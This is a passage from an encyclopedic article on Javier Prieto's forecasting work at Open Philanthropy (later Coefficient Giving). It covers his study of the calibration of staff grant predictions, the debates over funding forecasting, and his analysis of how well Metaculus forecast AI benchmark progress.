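# Javier Prieto: forecasting and evaluation work at Open Philanthropy

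## Career and role at Open Philanthropy

Javier Prieto is a forecasting specialist who joined the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy in 2021. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds work in fields including farm animal welfare, global health, biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI. Prieto has worked on its grants to outside forecasting projects and on the predictions its own staff make about their grants. In 2022 he wrote a study of how accurate those predictions were. In 2023 he wrote a study of forecasts of AI progress and a note on forecasts that depend on the result of an election.

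### Why a grantmaker scores its own predictions

A probabilistic forecast gives the likelihood of a future event as a number. This avoids the ambiguity of words like "probably", which, as Coefficient Giving points out, can mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another. It also lets anyone later compare the forecast with what happened.

Grant investigators at Open Philanthropy, the staff who examine possible grants and write the case for or against them, often add such forecasts to their write-ups. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, slides for a June 2022 workshop, Prieto (2022) showed a sample table from a Google document, with columns for a probability, a statement, a deadline and, eventually, a score. One row gave a 40% chance that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk by July 2022. Prieto had scored it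 as true because he was speaking at that workshop.

He gave several reasons for the practice. Investigators who see their scores might become more accurate, which in theory should lead to better grants on average and in the long run. The person who approves a grant can see from the numbers how sure the investigator is, and the organisation can later compare the grantee's results with what it expected at the start. Scored predictions also provide what Prieto called "silver standard" feedback when a grant's effects are hard to measure well, as with research on catastrophic risk. This last reason probably matters most to a funder like Open Philanthropy.

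Prieto explained that Open Philanthropy could not force busy investigators to switch to a forecasting app, so somebody had to extract the predictions from the write-ups and log them in a database. Somebody also had to ask for the scores and interpret them.

That last step takes more than counting hits and misses, since a 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200, and a forecaster there says "30%" every morning. Her calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is perfect, because it rains on 30% of the days. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. She lacks resolution, the ability to separate the days when it will rain from the days when it won't.

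Her rival says "90%" on 50 of the mornings and "10%" on the other 150. If it rains on 45 of his 90% days and 15 of his 10% days, he has both good calibration and good resolution. If it instead rains on 36 of the 90% days and 24 of the 10% days, he can still tell wet days from dry ones fairly well, but he is overconfident, because his forecasts are closer to 0% and 100% than the results justify. He could easily correct this by saying 72% wherever he used to say 90%, and 16% wherever he used to say 10%. Improving his resolution would be harder, because he would have to learn more about the weather.

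Like Open Philanthropy, the charity evaluator GiveWell scores predictions about its own grants. GiveWell (2024) found that its researchers were mildly overconfident. Events they had put below 50% happened slightly more often than forecast, and events above 50% slightly less often. GiveWell's biggest lesson was about how to make forecasting useful to its researchers. They had sometimes predicted the results of analyses they planned to do themselves, but had not done the analyses by the time the predictions fell due.

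Prieto was cautious about how much the exercise could achieve. He told the workshop that he was "very scared" of Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to improve their score on it. Investigators at Open Philanthropy both choose and score their own predictions, so they could improve their records by picking easy questions, perhaps without noticing. He also reported that some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions unconnected to decisions. Accurate forecasts do not guarantee good decisions either, because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. The public forecasting platform Metaculus partly addresses this by awarding more points on more popular questions, and prediction markets give similar weight to the questions traders care about, because traders put more money on them. At Open Philanthropy each question had one forecaster,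 and no such weighting was available.

### From physics to forecasting

The main source for Prieto's career is his Coefficient Giving staff page, *Javier Prieto*, as it stood on 18 November 2025. He holds a double BSc in physics and mathematics. Before he joined the organisation, he was an intern at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and spent two years as a freelance "mathy tech person". Since 2018 he has taken part in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good, mainly through its local community in Spain. The page gives no years for the degree, the internship or the freelance work.

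Prieto joined Open Philanthropy in 2021. On 19 February 2024 the organisation announced that forecasting was now an official focus area (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). Benjamin Tereick, an economist who had studied long-term forecasts at the Global Priorities Institute, had joined in August 2023 to lead the work. As of January 2024 his team had two full-time members, himself and Prieto, who had recently moved from Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team. That team had until then also handled the organisation's forecasting grants, so Prieto went from a team that worked partly on forecasting to one that worked only on it.

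By April 2024, Open Philanthropy described Prieto as supporting the forecasting efforts led by Tereick, both by funding outside projects and through "internal-facing initiatives in foresight and evaluation". The description had barely changed by November 2025, when his title was Senior Program Associate, Forecasting. In a 2026 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving said that people at this grade investigate funding opportunities, develop ideas that lead to grants, and occasionally do research and evaluation, which is the kind of work Prieto has published.

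### The forecasting team and its grants

The team made grants and ran the organisation's internal forecasting, which included managing forecasting services for other staff. Tereick said this internal work would be "less public", and named Prieto's 2022 report as an example of the insights the team would occasionally publish.

Open Philanthropy had supported forecasting projects since 2015, before the team existed, including research by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who showed that selecting good forecasters, training them and combining their forecasts improves accuracy. In 2024, Open Philanthropy reported 22 grants worth more than $26 million on its programme page, *Forecasting*. A year later, it reported 31 grants worth more than $44 million there.

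The grants varied greatly in size. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus* (2026), an entry copied from the grants database, records $5.5 million for developing the Metaculus platform in May 2022, well before the two-person team existed. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $10,080,000 over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* describes them as support for the science of forecasting and for its use in high-stakes policy decisions. Longterm Wiki's *Sage* (2026) lists a contract of only $7,275 in November 2024 for Sage, which makes forecasting tools, to supply questions about AI in 2025. The public descriptions do not credit Prieto with any of these grants.

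### The objections of 2024

The announcement met with scepticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where Tereick posted a copy. One commenter had not yet seen a robust case for spending charitable funds on forecasting, and suspected that it appealed to the movement because the movement attracts curious people with scientific backgrounds who like games. Another, then ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, said that forecasting, like the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, is fun and has some relation to useful things but is not useful itself. A defender noted that the movement's interest in forecasting is much older than the game-like platforms.

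A harder objection was that if forecasters produce useful information about the future, companies whose survival depends on such information should pay for it. One commenter asked whether Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute had any significant commercial clients. A reply argued that good forecasts may raise the share price, but an executive receives only a small part of that gain and bears all the embarrassment when the forecasts expose a bad prediction. Somebody then asked why the owners don't pay for the forecasts.

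Tereick conceded that judgmental forecasting, which relies on a person's judgement rather than a statistical model fitted to large sets of data, had succeeded less than one might have expected ten years earlier. He also conceded that his team would ask applicants "why is this project a non-profit?" more often than grantmakers in other fields do. But he pointed out that forecasting in general is a large industry in finance, marketing and sport, and he thought that making judgmental forecasting work equally well was harder but solvable. He added that there might be a free-rider problem, because everyone else would copy the solution from whoever paid to find it. Forecasting had also taken only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, which he thought could be justified without a multi-billion-dollar industry.

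The free-rider point is a fair explanation of why a useful method might lack buyers, but people could say the same of a useless one. The 1% figure is a weaker argument, because it shows only that the spending was small. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with ties to Sage, asked in the same thread whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. He thought most of the organisation's past forecasting grants were much less valuable than its AI safety grants, though he did not claim with any confidence that the programme should not exist. He doubted that the platforms had shown much public effect for their cost, and thought that people in effective altruism overrate forecasting as a cause while the rest of the world underrates it. He added that people in the movement often overrate the opinions of "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

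Grant totals don't include the staff time Open Philanthropy spends on forecasting, and Prieto's own career came up in a discussion of how to allocate staff. Ozzie Gooen, who was more hopeful about forecasting, argued that Open Philanthropy could enlarge its small team for technical AI safety grants without taking much capacity from forecasting. Lifland replied that Gooen might be underestimating how easily the organisation could shift effort between forecasting and AI safety, particularly the governance team. Gooen then likened forecasting to accounting, saying that it seldom produces a large, clear decision but steers an organisation in a better direction. He also said he had been surprised that "Javier went from governance to forecasting", and acknowledged that, with full knowledge of the situation, he might recommend moving resources the other way.

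Tereick and a critic in the thread also disagreed about whether forecasting had affected how resources are allocated, though neither gave figures. The critic argued that superforecasters are far less worried about existential risk than the typical effective altruist, and that this had made no visible difference to how the movement spends its money. Tereick cited the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, as a success that had changed some people's beliefs and, as a result, the allocation of resources and careers.

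### The end of the Forecasting Fund

At the start of 2026 the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, still planned to expand. In Coefficient Giving's *[Closed] Request for Proposals* it invited proposals for AI systems that make forecasts or support sound reasoning, and planned to give $8–10 million to those received by 6 February. On 25 February the organisation added a notice that it was winding down the fund. It would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer of them than it had announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

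Coefficient Giving gave no reason, either in that notice or on the fund's own page, but said that key forecasting grants would continue through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice posted on 19 March by a research centre at the University of Washington, also lists forecasting among the topics of the funder's rolling call for programmes and events.

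The latest available source for Prieto's position is his staff page from November 2025. The closure is weak evidence about what he did next, because the forecasting team had internal duties besides its grants. Coefficient Giving's staff page *Benjamin Tereick*, from February 2026, still listed Tereick as responsible for the internal forecasting system. Prieto may have stayed with that work, moved to another fund or left.

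Grants for forecasting were going to continue after the closure, so the argument over money did too. Later in 2026, a former number one on Manifold, whom commenters address as Marcus, published a forum post titled *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that the movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting and argued that this should have produced something concrete by now, as other donations have bought malaria nets and cage-free hens. He compared forecasters to blockchain enthusiasts, who start with a tool and then look for a problem. He granted that a few speculative grants had made sense early on because the payoff might have been huge, but argued that by the same logic a funder must stop when the payoff does not come. He also argued that if forecasts were valuable, donors would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but they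 had paid for platforms and tools instead.

Some practitioners agreed with that last part. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice to organisations, corrected Marcus's claim that the centre had received millions in grants, saying that most of its income came from client projects. But he agreed that funders had put too much into platforms and research and too little into helping decision-makers. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, another forum post by a practitioner, goes further and argues that even organisations within effective altruism seldom change their decisions because of a forecast. Prieto had reported a mild version of this problem at Open Philanthropy four years earlier.

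The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the longest defence. He said the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but that he could share few details. He could describe one example, which involved Coefficient Giving. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected AI systems to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and this helped prompt Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks. The example is real but weak evidence, because Coefficient Giving is one of the institute's funders. He also acknowledged that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that the impact of the research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

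Other replies discussed what donors get from funding forecasting. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, saw little point in paying for finer calibration, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%. He had investigated a grant to set up forecasting at a security think tank, where almost everyone he spoke to considered the forecasts a by-product. They valued the process more because it forced people to frame useful questions and discuss their disagreements openly. An economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said she would no longer run an experiment without forecasts to help decide the sample size. In her data, as few as five forecasts captured much of the benefit of a crowd. Another commenter noted that this benefit may not carry over to public platforms,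 because the people who answer on her platform tend to know the subject.

In a later reply to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader said that the institute's defence had little in it besides arguments about AI, so donors should compare the institute with everything else they could fund in AI safety. The chief executive broadly accepted the comparison. Lifland had proposed the same test in 2024, and forecasting grants made through Navigating Transformative AI will presumably have to pass it.

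## How accurate were Open Philanthropy's own predictions?

Open Philanthropy's grant investigators were fairly good at judging how confident to be in their predictions, but much worse at telling which ones would come true. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) bases this finding on 743 predictions that investigators made about their grants and later marked true or false.

### From write-up to score

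According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016. Luke Muehlhauser was then the main person responsible for improving forecasting there. That October, Muehlhauser (2016) admitted in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that the organisation was encouraging predictions but doing little to ensure that anyone could score them later.

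By 2022, each grant write-up had an optional section for predictions, with advice to investigators to look through their own text for expectations or worries they could turn into forecasts. After Open Philanthropy approved a grant, staff copied its predictions into Salesforce, a commercial database. If the grant came up for renewal, the investigator scored the old predictions then, because she would be finding out how the first grant had gone anyway. Otherwise, staff asked her for scores after the predictions' deadlines had passed.

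Salesforce then drew a calibration chart for each investigator and each team. Each chart grouped forecasts into ranges, such as 65% to 75%, and plotted the share that had come true, with a bar showing the uncertainty. Prieto's rule of thumb was that if the bar overlaps the line of perfect calibration, there is no strong evidence of a problem in that range.

Most write-ups contained three to eight predictions, and investigators made about one prediction for every $1 million granted. One prediction was a 20% chance that researchers would test a COVID-19 vaccine in a human challenge trial, which deliberately infects volunteers, by July 2022. Another was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 2018. Some predictions were harder to score objectively. One was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, which was partly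 a forecast of the investigator's own opinion. Another was a 60% chance that a grantee would make several different hires by two different deadlines, with no rule for scoring a partial success.

### The calibration table

On 16 March 2022 the database held 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,448 were not yet due, and 57 had no end date and so could never be marked false. Of the remaining 1,345, investigators had marked 382 true and 361 false. They had marked another 115 "not assessed" because the wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, a condition in the prediction was not met, or the grant never happened. The other 487 were overdue, mostly because the grant was still active and might be renewed.

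The table covers the 743 predictions scored as true or false, grouped by the probability the investigator stated. Each range includes its upper end but not its lower end, so a forecast of exactly 90% belongs to the 80–90% row. This matters because the forecasts clustered around round numbers, as Prieto told the June 2022 workshop.

| Stated probability | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
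| 0–10% | 5 | 39 | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 32 | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 36 | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 82 | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 3 | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated except above 90%, and possibly between 70% and 80%. He advised the typical investigator to lower their probability whenever something felt almost certain, but said each should check their own calibration chart first because investigators varied a lot.

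The top row has only eight forecasts, so its share is a rough estimate of the underlying rate. Prieto put a 90% credible interval around each share. He started by assuming that every underlying rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After T true and F false predictions, this gives a Beta(T+1, F+1) distribution for the rate, and the interval covers the middle 90% of that distribution. For the top row, the distribution is Beta(6, 4) and the interval runs from about 35% to 83%. It is very wide, but all of it lies below 90%. The 60–70% row, with 130 forecasts, has a much narrower interval of about 59% to 73%.

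The top row is still weak evidence on its own. With ten 90% intervals, even perfectly calibrated forecasters should expect about one miss by chance. Predictions about the same grant also tend to succeed or fail together, so eight forecasts provide less evidence than eight independent ones would.

### The Brier score and its three parts

To measure resolution as well as calibration, Prieto used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

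Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217. To see where it came from, one can split it into three parts:

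Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. In this sample b was 382/743, or 0.514, so the uncertainty was 0.250, almost the highest value possible. Someone who knew the base rate and forecast it every time would get this score.

Resolution is the average squared distance between the share of forecasts that came true in each row of the table and the base rate, with each row weighted by its number of forecasts. For example, 11% of events in the 0–10% row happened, 40 percentage points below the base rate of 51%, so its 44 forecasts add a lot. The 151 forecasts in the 40–50% row add very little, because 46% of those events happened, which is close to the base rate. Resolution over all ten rows is 0.037, out of a possible 0.250.

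Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the shares of predictions that came true. On his workshop slides, Prieto gave the full sum as 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

An error of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points between what investigators said and what happened. Removing it entirely would have improved their score only to 0.213. Almost all the room for improvement was in resolution. Open Philanthropy had about the same resolution as a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 71% for half of the questions and 32% for the other half, so its predictions gave useful but limited information about a grant.

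The overdue predictions could change the result somewhat. If all 487 had turned out no better than chance, the average including them would have been about 0.230.

Individual scores also varied widely around the average. The median score for a single prediction was 0.16, so half the time the investigator had given at least a 60% probability to what happened. A quarter of predictions scored worse than 0.25, the score for assigning a 50% probability. A quarter of the focus areas with at least $10 million in grants also did no better than 0.25.

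### Why resolution was weak

Prieto passed on Muehlhauser's explanation that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge and practising. For good resolution, they have to gather information about the particular question and turn it carefully into a number, but investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

In 2016, Muehlhauser reported that a few hours of training can greatly improve calibration, at least on trivia questions, and found it plausible that knowledge of a subject helps more with resolution. Grant investigators know their subjects well, but if his explanation is right, they did not spend the time to use that knowledge.

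A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Prieto also posted the study, suggested instead that investigators had picked the questions they were most unsure about. He had noticed this habit in his own forecasting, and sometimes rolled a die to set the threshold in a question. Prieto agreed this was possible and pointed to the base rate of about 50%. This is weak support, since questions with obvious answers would have the same base rate if half the answers were yes and half were no. The forecasts are better evidence. About half were above 40% and no higher than 70%, so investigators felt unsure about many of their questions. But they might have felt more sure after an hour's research, in which case Muehlhauser's explanation would also be right.

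Depending on which explanation is right, the remedy is to spend more time on each forecast or to ask different questions. Prieto doubted that more time would be worth it, because calibration alone is fairly useful for decisions and takes much less effort to achieve, and because investigators have many other duties.

### Were the investigators overconfident?

Charles Dillon, who had studied the accuracy of amateur forecasters, objected on the forum to the claim that the predictions were well calibrated everywhere below 90%. Events happened more often than forecast in the two lowest rows of the table and less often in the three highest. Each gap might be due to chance, but together they looked to him like decent evidence of general overconfidence.

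Prieto called this a very good point and ran three checks. He first pooled all the forecasts into two groups, below and above 50%. Both groups were off in the direction of overconfidence, but the 90% intervals included perfect calibration.

He then calculated an overconfidence score that Metaculus uses, and got 0.175. According to Dillon's *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, this means the forecasts would have had the best possible Brier score if each had been 17.5% closer to 50%, so that a forecast of 90% became 83%. Dillon had found that on PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions, people who made a single prediction scored about 48%, those with 11 to 25 predictions scored 22%, and those with 26 to 100 scored 11%. Open Philanthropy's investigators were therefore about as overconfident as moderately experienced hobbyists. Prieto did not know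 how to calculate an interval for his figure.

For the last check, Prieto fitted a straight line to the ten points of the calibration curve. A slope below 1 suggests overconfidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.772 to 0.996. He considered this the strongest of his three results. But his method gave the row with eight forecasts as much influence as the row with 151. Another commenter, Dan Keys, recommended treating each of the 743 predictions as a separate data point. An approximation from the table, with every forecast placed at the middle of its range, gives a slope of about 0.84 and an interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so the evidence is about as strong as Prieto thought.

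In April 2023 a reader, Diego Oliveira, wrote that he only forecasts between 50% and 100%, since a 20% chance that something happens is an 80% chance that it doesn't. Converting the table's forecasts this way shows that investigators were at least 90% sure in 52 cases and right in 44 of them, or 85%. They were right 80% of the time when they were between 80% and 90% sure, and 71% of the time when they were between 70% and 80% sure. Dillon was therefore probably right that the overconfidence was not confined to eight unlucky forecasts. It was mild, like the overconfidence GiveWell later found among its own researchers.

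Keys also warned against assuming that everyone was overconfident. Well-calibrated people seldom use extreme probabilities, so a small overconfident group can supply many of the forecasts near 0% and 100%. If overconfident people made a quarter of all predictions, they might still make half of those above 80%. Prieto thought the most promising approach was to analyze each person's predictions separately, which the personal dashboards already more or less did.

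### Comparisons with other forecasters

Prieto called the score of 0.217 "rather modest" and compared it with two others. Untrained participants in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's research project on forecasting world events, scored 0.21 in their first year. The Metaculus community averaged 0.150 on yes-or-no questions as of May 2022.

He warned that the questions were very different. Both projects also let people update their forecasts as news came in and averaged the scores over time, whereas Open Philanthropy's investigators forecast each question only once. Base rates also affect the scores. Dillon cites an estimate that about 29% of Metaculus questions had resolved positively by late 2019. Someone who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.206 on those questions, better than the investigators' 0.217. The gap between 0.217 and 0.150 is therefore weak evidence of who was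 better at forecasting.

### Longer horizons did not hurt accuracy

About half of the predictions had time horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Prieto found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy, although one would expect longer-range predictions to be less accurate.

He suggested this was because investigators chose their own questions and may have avoided long-range ones that looked too hard to predict. Some forecasts also depend more on how a process unfolds than on how much time passes. If a research project starts a year late, its results come a year later but are no harder to predict.

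Results from other forecasters fit this account. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon grew. On PredictionBook, where users choose what to forecast, Dillon found that accuracy rose with the horizon, with the Brier score improving from 0.162 for horizons under a year to 0.140 for those over five years. Metaculus, where users write most of the questions but everyone can answer them, was in between. Prieto hoped to test the idea on Hypermind, where the questions come from paying clients.

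If he is right, investigators' forecasts might be much less accurate on long-range questions that someone else picked, so the finding is no reason to trust those forecasts.

### Questions chosen and scored by the same person

Investigators usually scored their own predictions because they were the ones in touch with the grantee. Besides the risk that they would pick easy questions, Prieto acknowledged that they might settle ambiguous cases in their own favour. He also said he formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data, and described the exercise as "narrative speculations" rather than scientific testing.

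Few of the forecasts were confident and their overall score was not good, which suggests that people weren't choosing easy questions to improve their records. Generous scoring of ambiguous cases is harder to rule out, because only the investigators knew the details.

One forum commenter was more worried that investigators would make predictions about unimportant parts of a grant, in which case their accuracy would not carry over to important ones. He proposed that a colleague read each write-up and ask the investigator for predictions. Prieto shared the concern "for exactly the opposite reason". The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast by the same amount however important the question is, so people might give important questions no more thought than trivial ones.

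Open Philanthropy was already trying something like this proposal, but Prieto expected it to be hard to expand. Writing a good question requires a lot of background on the grant, most of it confidential, and investigators have little time to explain it. In the Prieto slides, he added that outsiders who pressed grantees for scores could damage the relationship. He wondered whether investigators should make fewer predictions about single grants and more about broad questions of strategy.

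Keys suggested checking for optimism by comparing predictions of good outcomes with predictions of bad ones. The database recorded which were which, but only 2% of predictions were about bad outcomes, too few for a comparison. A rougher check is to compare the average forecast with how often the predicted events happened. If each forecast is set to the middle of its range, the average probability was about 50%, and 51% of the events happened. Keys, working from the published chart, had also thought optimism was probably not a major problem.

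Another commenter, Benjamin Stewart, asked whether investigators might inflate a forecast to sell a grant. An investigator who wants approval has a reason to write 95% when she believes 80%, and this could explain the poor results above 90%. Prieto did not answer this directly. Only eight of the 743 forecasts were above 90%, so if investigators were exaggerating, they rarely gave numbers that high. Stewart also asked how forecasts affected grant decisions. Prieto said he wasn't sure and would defer to the people who make those decisions, but he believed they treated predictions as just one piece of evidence.

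Prieto said the organisation was showing investigators their own statistics in the hope that they would find them useful. But as of 2022, according to one of his slides, the predictions did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants, but it appears to have published no accuracy figures since March 2022.

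## How well did Metaculus forecast AI progress?

In the early 2020s, forecasters on Metaculus predicted AI progress somewhat better than chance, but underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) bases these findings on 69 questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. The forecasters did not judge whether their own forecasts came true, so one of the main doubts about Prieto's earlier study of grant predictions does not apply here.

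### The tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019. Metaculus received a $100,000 contract that July, according to *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, a page from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's advice. Hypermind ran the questions in parallel, and Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists a $121,124 contract for Hypermind in March 2021. Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts.

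The 111 questions fell into four categories. Some asked how well the best AI system would score on a benchmark, a standard test such as a set of text or image tasks. Others asked about computing power, such as how much a dollar would buy in the best graphics processor (GPU) or how much the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would have in total. A third group asked how many papers in some branch of machine learning would appear online by a certain date. The rest were about economic indicators, such as the market value of particular technology companies.

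Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) announced a $50,000 prize pool. Of this, $43,500 was for forecasting and $6,500 for essays on the long-term future of AI, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*. The forecasting took place in three overlapping rounds between December 2020 and April 2021.

Prieto presumed that the prize money had made people forecast more carefully. But Metaculus's rules required participants to answer every question in a round to qualify for its prizes, so some probably guessed on subjects they knew little about. Metaculus also planned to pay the prizes before the longest-range questions resolved, so the answers to those questions could not affect who won.

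By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The questions' time horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, so these 69 were mostly those with shorter horizons. For each, Prieto used the Metaculus prediction, which combines users' forecasts, as it stood when the question closed to new forecasts.

### Testing for bias

The answer to a typical question was a number, so the forecast was a probability distribution over possible numbers. To test for bias, Prieto first found where the true value fell in that distribution.

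Suppose a question asks for the best AI score on a reading test at the end of 2022. The Metaculus prediction gives a 50% chance that the score will be below 80 and a 90% chance that it will be below 88. If the best score turns out to be 88, its position in the distribution is 0.9, so AI did much better than forecasters expected.

Lower numbers are better on some benchmarks, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Prieto reversed the scale for questions about these benchmarks, turning a position of 0.1 into 0.9, so that a high position always meant faster progress than expected.

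If the forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. Too many high positions would mean forecasters expected too little progress, and too many at both ends would mean their distributions were too narrow.

Prieto used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the positions were evenly spread. The test finds the largest gap between the share of positions below any point and the share expected there if they were evenly spread. With 69 questions, a gap of at least about 16 percentage points would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap was smaller than that, so Prieto found no evidence of bias across the whole tournament.

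But the test could easily have missed a real problem. Prieto also found that when a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the distribution than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, only a fifth of such values would fall below the 10th percentile. If about half of the forecasts were too optimistic, more than a quarter of all the true values fell below the 10th percentile. That would be at least 15 points above the expected 10%, a gap just short of significance. Forecasters probably gave too little weight to very slow progress.

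The overall result also hid errors in opposite directions. Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of papers. It overestimated the economic indicators too, but by so little that chance could explain the error.

In a footnote, Prieto tested whether benchmarks really differed from the other categories. He calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average position in each category. The benchmark interval did not overlap with the intervals for compute or papers, but it overlapped with the economic indicators interval by two percentage points. However, a regression put all three categories below benchmarks, with p-values under 0.01.

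Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the averages is significant, so the small overlap here doesn't rule out a significant difference. A bigger weakness is that both methods treat the questions as independent. Forecasts on related questions tend to be wrong together, as with predictions about the same grant. One strong new model can raise the scores on several benchmarks at once, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the p-values suggest.

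### Did the other categories measure AI progress?

Prieto's results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects, and the attention it gets, lag behind. He had several doubts about this interpretation. The supercomputers in the compute questions mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs, the chips that AI developers rely on. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a time that "felt qualitatively different" to him from mid-2023.

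He gave another reason for doubt in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The biggest misses on compute came from spikes in GPU prices, which he attributed to supply problems after the COVID-19 pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Both causes were temporary. Metaculus users had overestimated how much computing power a dollar would buy, but this was a mistake about the chip market and is weak evidence of their view of AI.

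The benchmark finding does not have this problem, since benchmark scores directly measure what AI systems can do. A commenter who worked for Metaculus asked Prieto how likely the platform was to underestimate benchmark progress again on a similar number of new questions. Prieto did not give a probability for that, but he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He said this might not continue, because progress could slow down or forecasters could learn from their mistakes. He wouldn't bet on a slowdown, but he thought some of the learning had already happened, and said it had "certainly happened to me".

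### The log score

To measure accuracy, Prieto used the log score, which compares the forecast with a uniform one that treats every value in the question's range as equally likely:

Log score = log₂ (f(x) / u(x))

Here x is the true value, f(x) is the forecast's probability density at x, and u(x) is the density under a uniform forecast. For some questions, the uniform forecast is uniform on a logarithmic scale. A score of 0 means the forecast did no better than the uniform one. Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 100, and a forecaster spreads a 40% probability evenly between 70 and 80. If the answer is 75, her density there is four times the uniform density, and she scores 2. If she had put only 5% on that range, her density would have been half the uniform density, and she would have scored −1.

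The average score in the tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions with numerical answers. If Metaculus used base-2 logarithms, as in the formula above, forecasters typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the density that a uniform distribution would give it in the tournament, and about 4.5 times on the site as a whole. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero.

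Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance and had done worse than usual despite the prize money. He suggested that the questions might have been harder than most, or that forecasters had put less effort or care into them.

The commenter from Metaculus objected that the comparison was unfair. Participants had two months to forecast in each round, so many questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on the site. Forecasting is much easier when people can keep updating until shortly before the answer is known. The commenter recommended averaging each question's score over the whole time it was open, although he expected the overall picture to look similar. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat if other questions usually closed much later, but he had not checked whether they did.

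The commenter also warned that "better than uniform" can mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives each possible total of two fair dice exactly the right probability. A uniform forecast gives each of the 11 totals a probability of 1/11. The perfect forecast beats it only when the total is between 5 and 9, which happens two-thirds of the time. A perfect forecaster would therefore have a lower success rate than the 70% Prieto reported for Metaculus. The average log score would be only about 0.19, because dice are hard to predict even for someone who knows the exact probabilities.

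Prieto replied that anyone who knows the dice are fair should use that knowledge as the baseline instead of a uniform distribution. For the AI questions, he had assumed that no baseline better than a uniform one was available. That is a reasonable defence of his method, but the dice example still shows that a low score can come from an unpredictable question. The score also depends on the range the question writer chose, since a very wide range makes the uniform forecast easy to beat. The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 is therefore weak evidence that people forecast AI less skilfully than other subjects.

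### Horizon, crowd size and an earlier series

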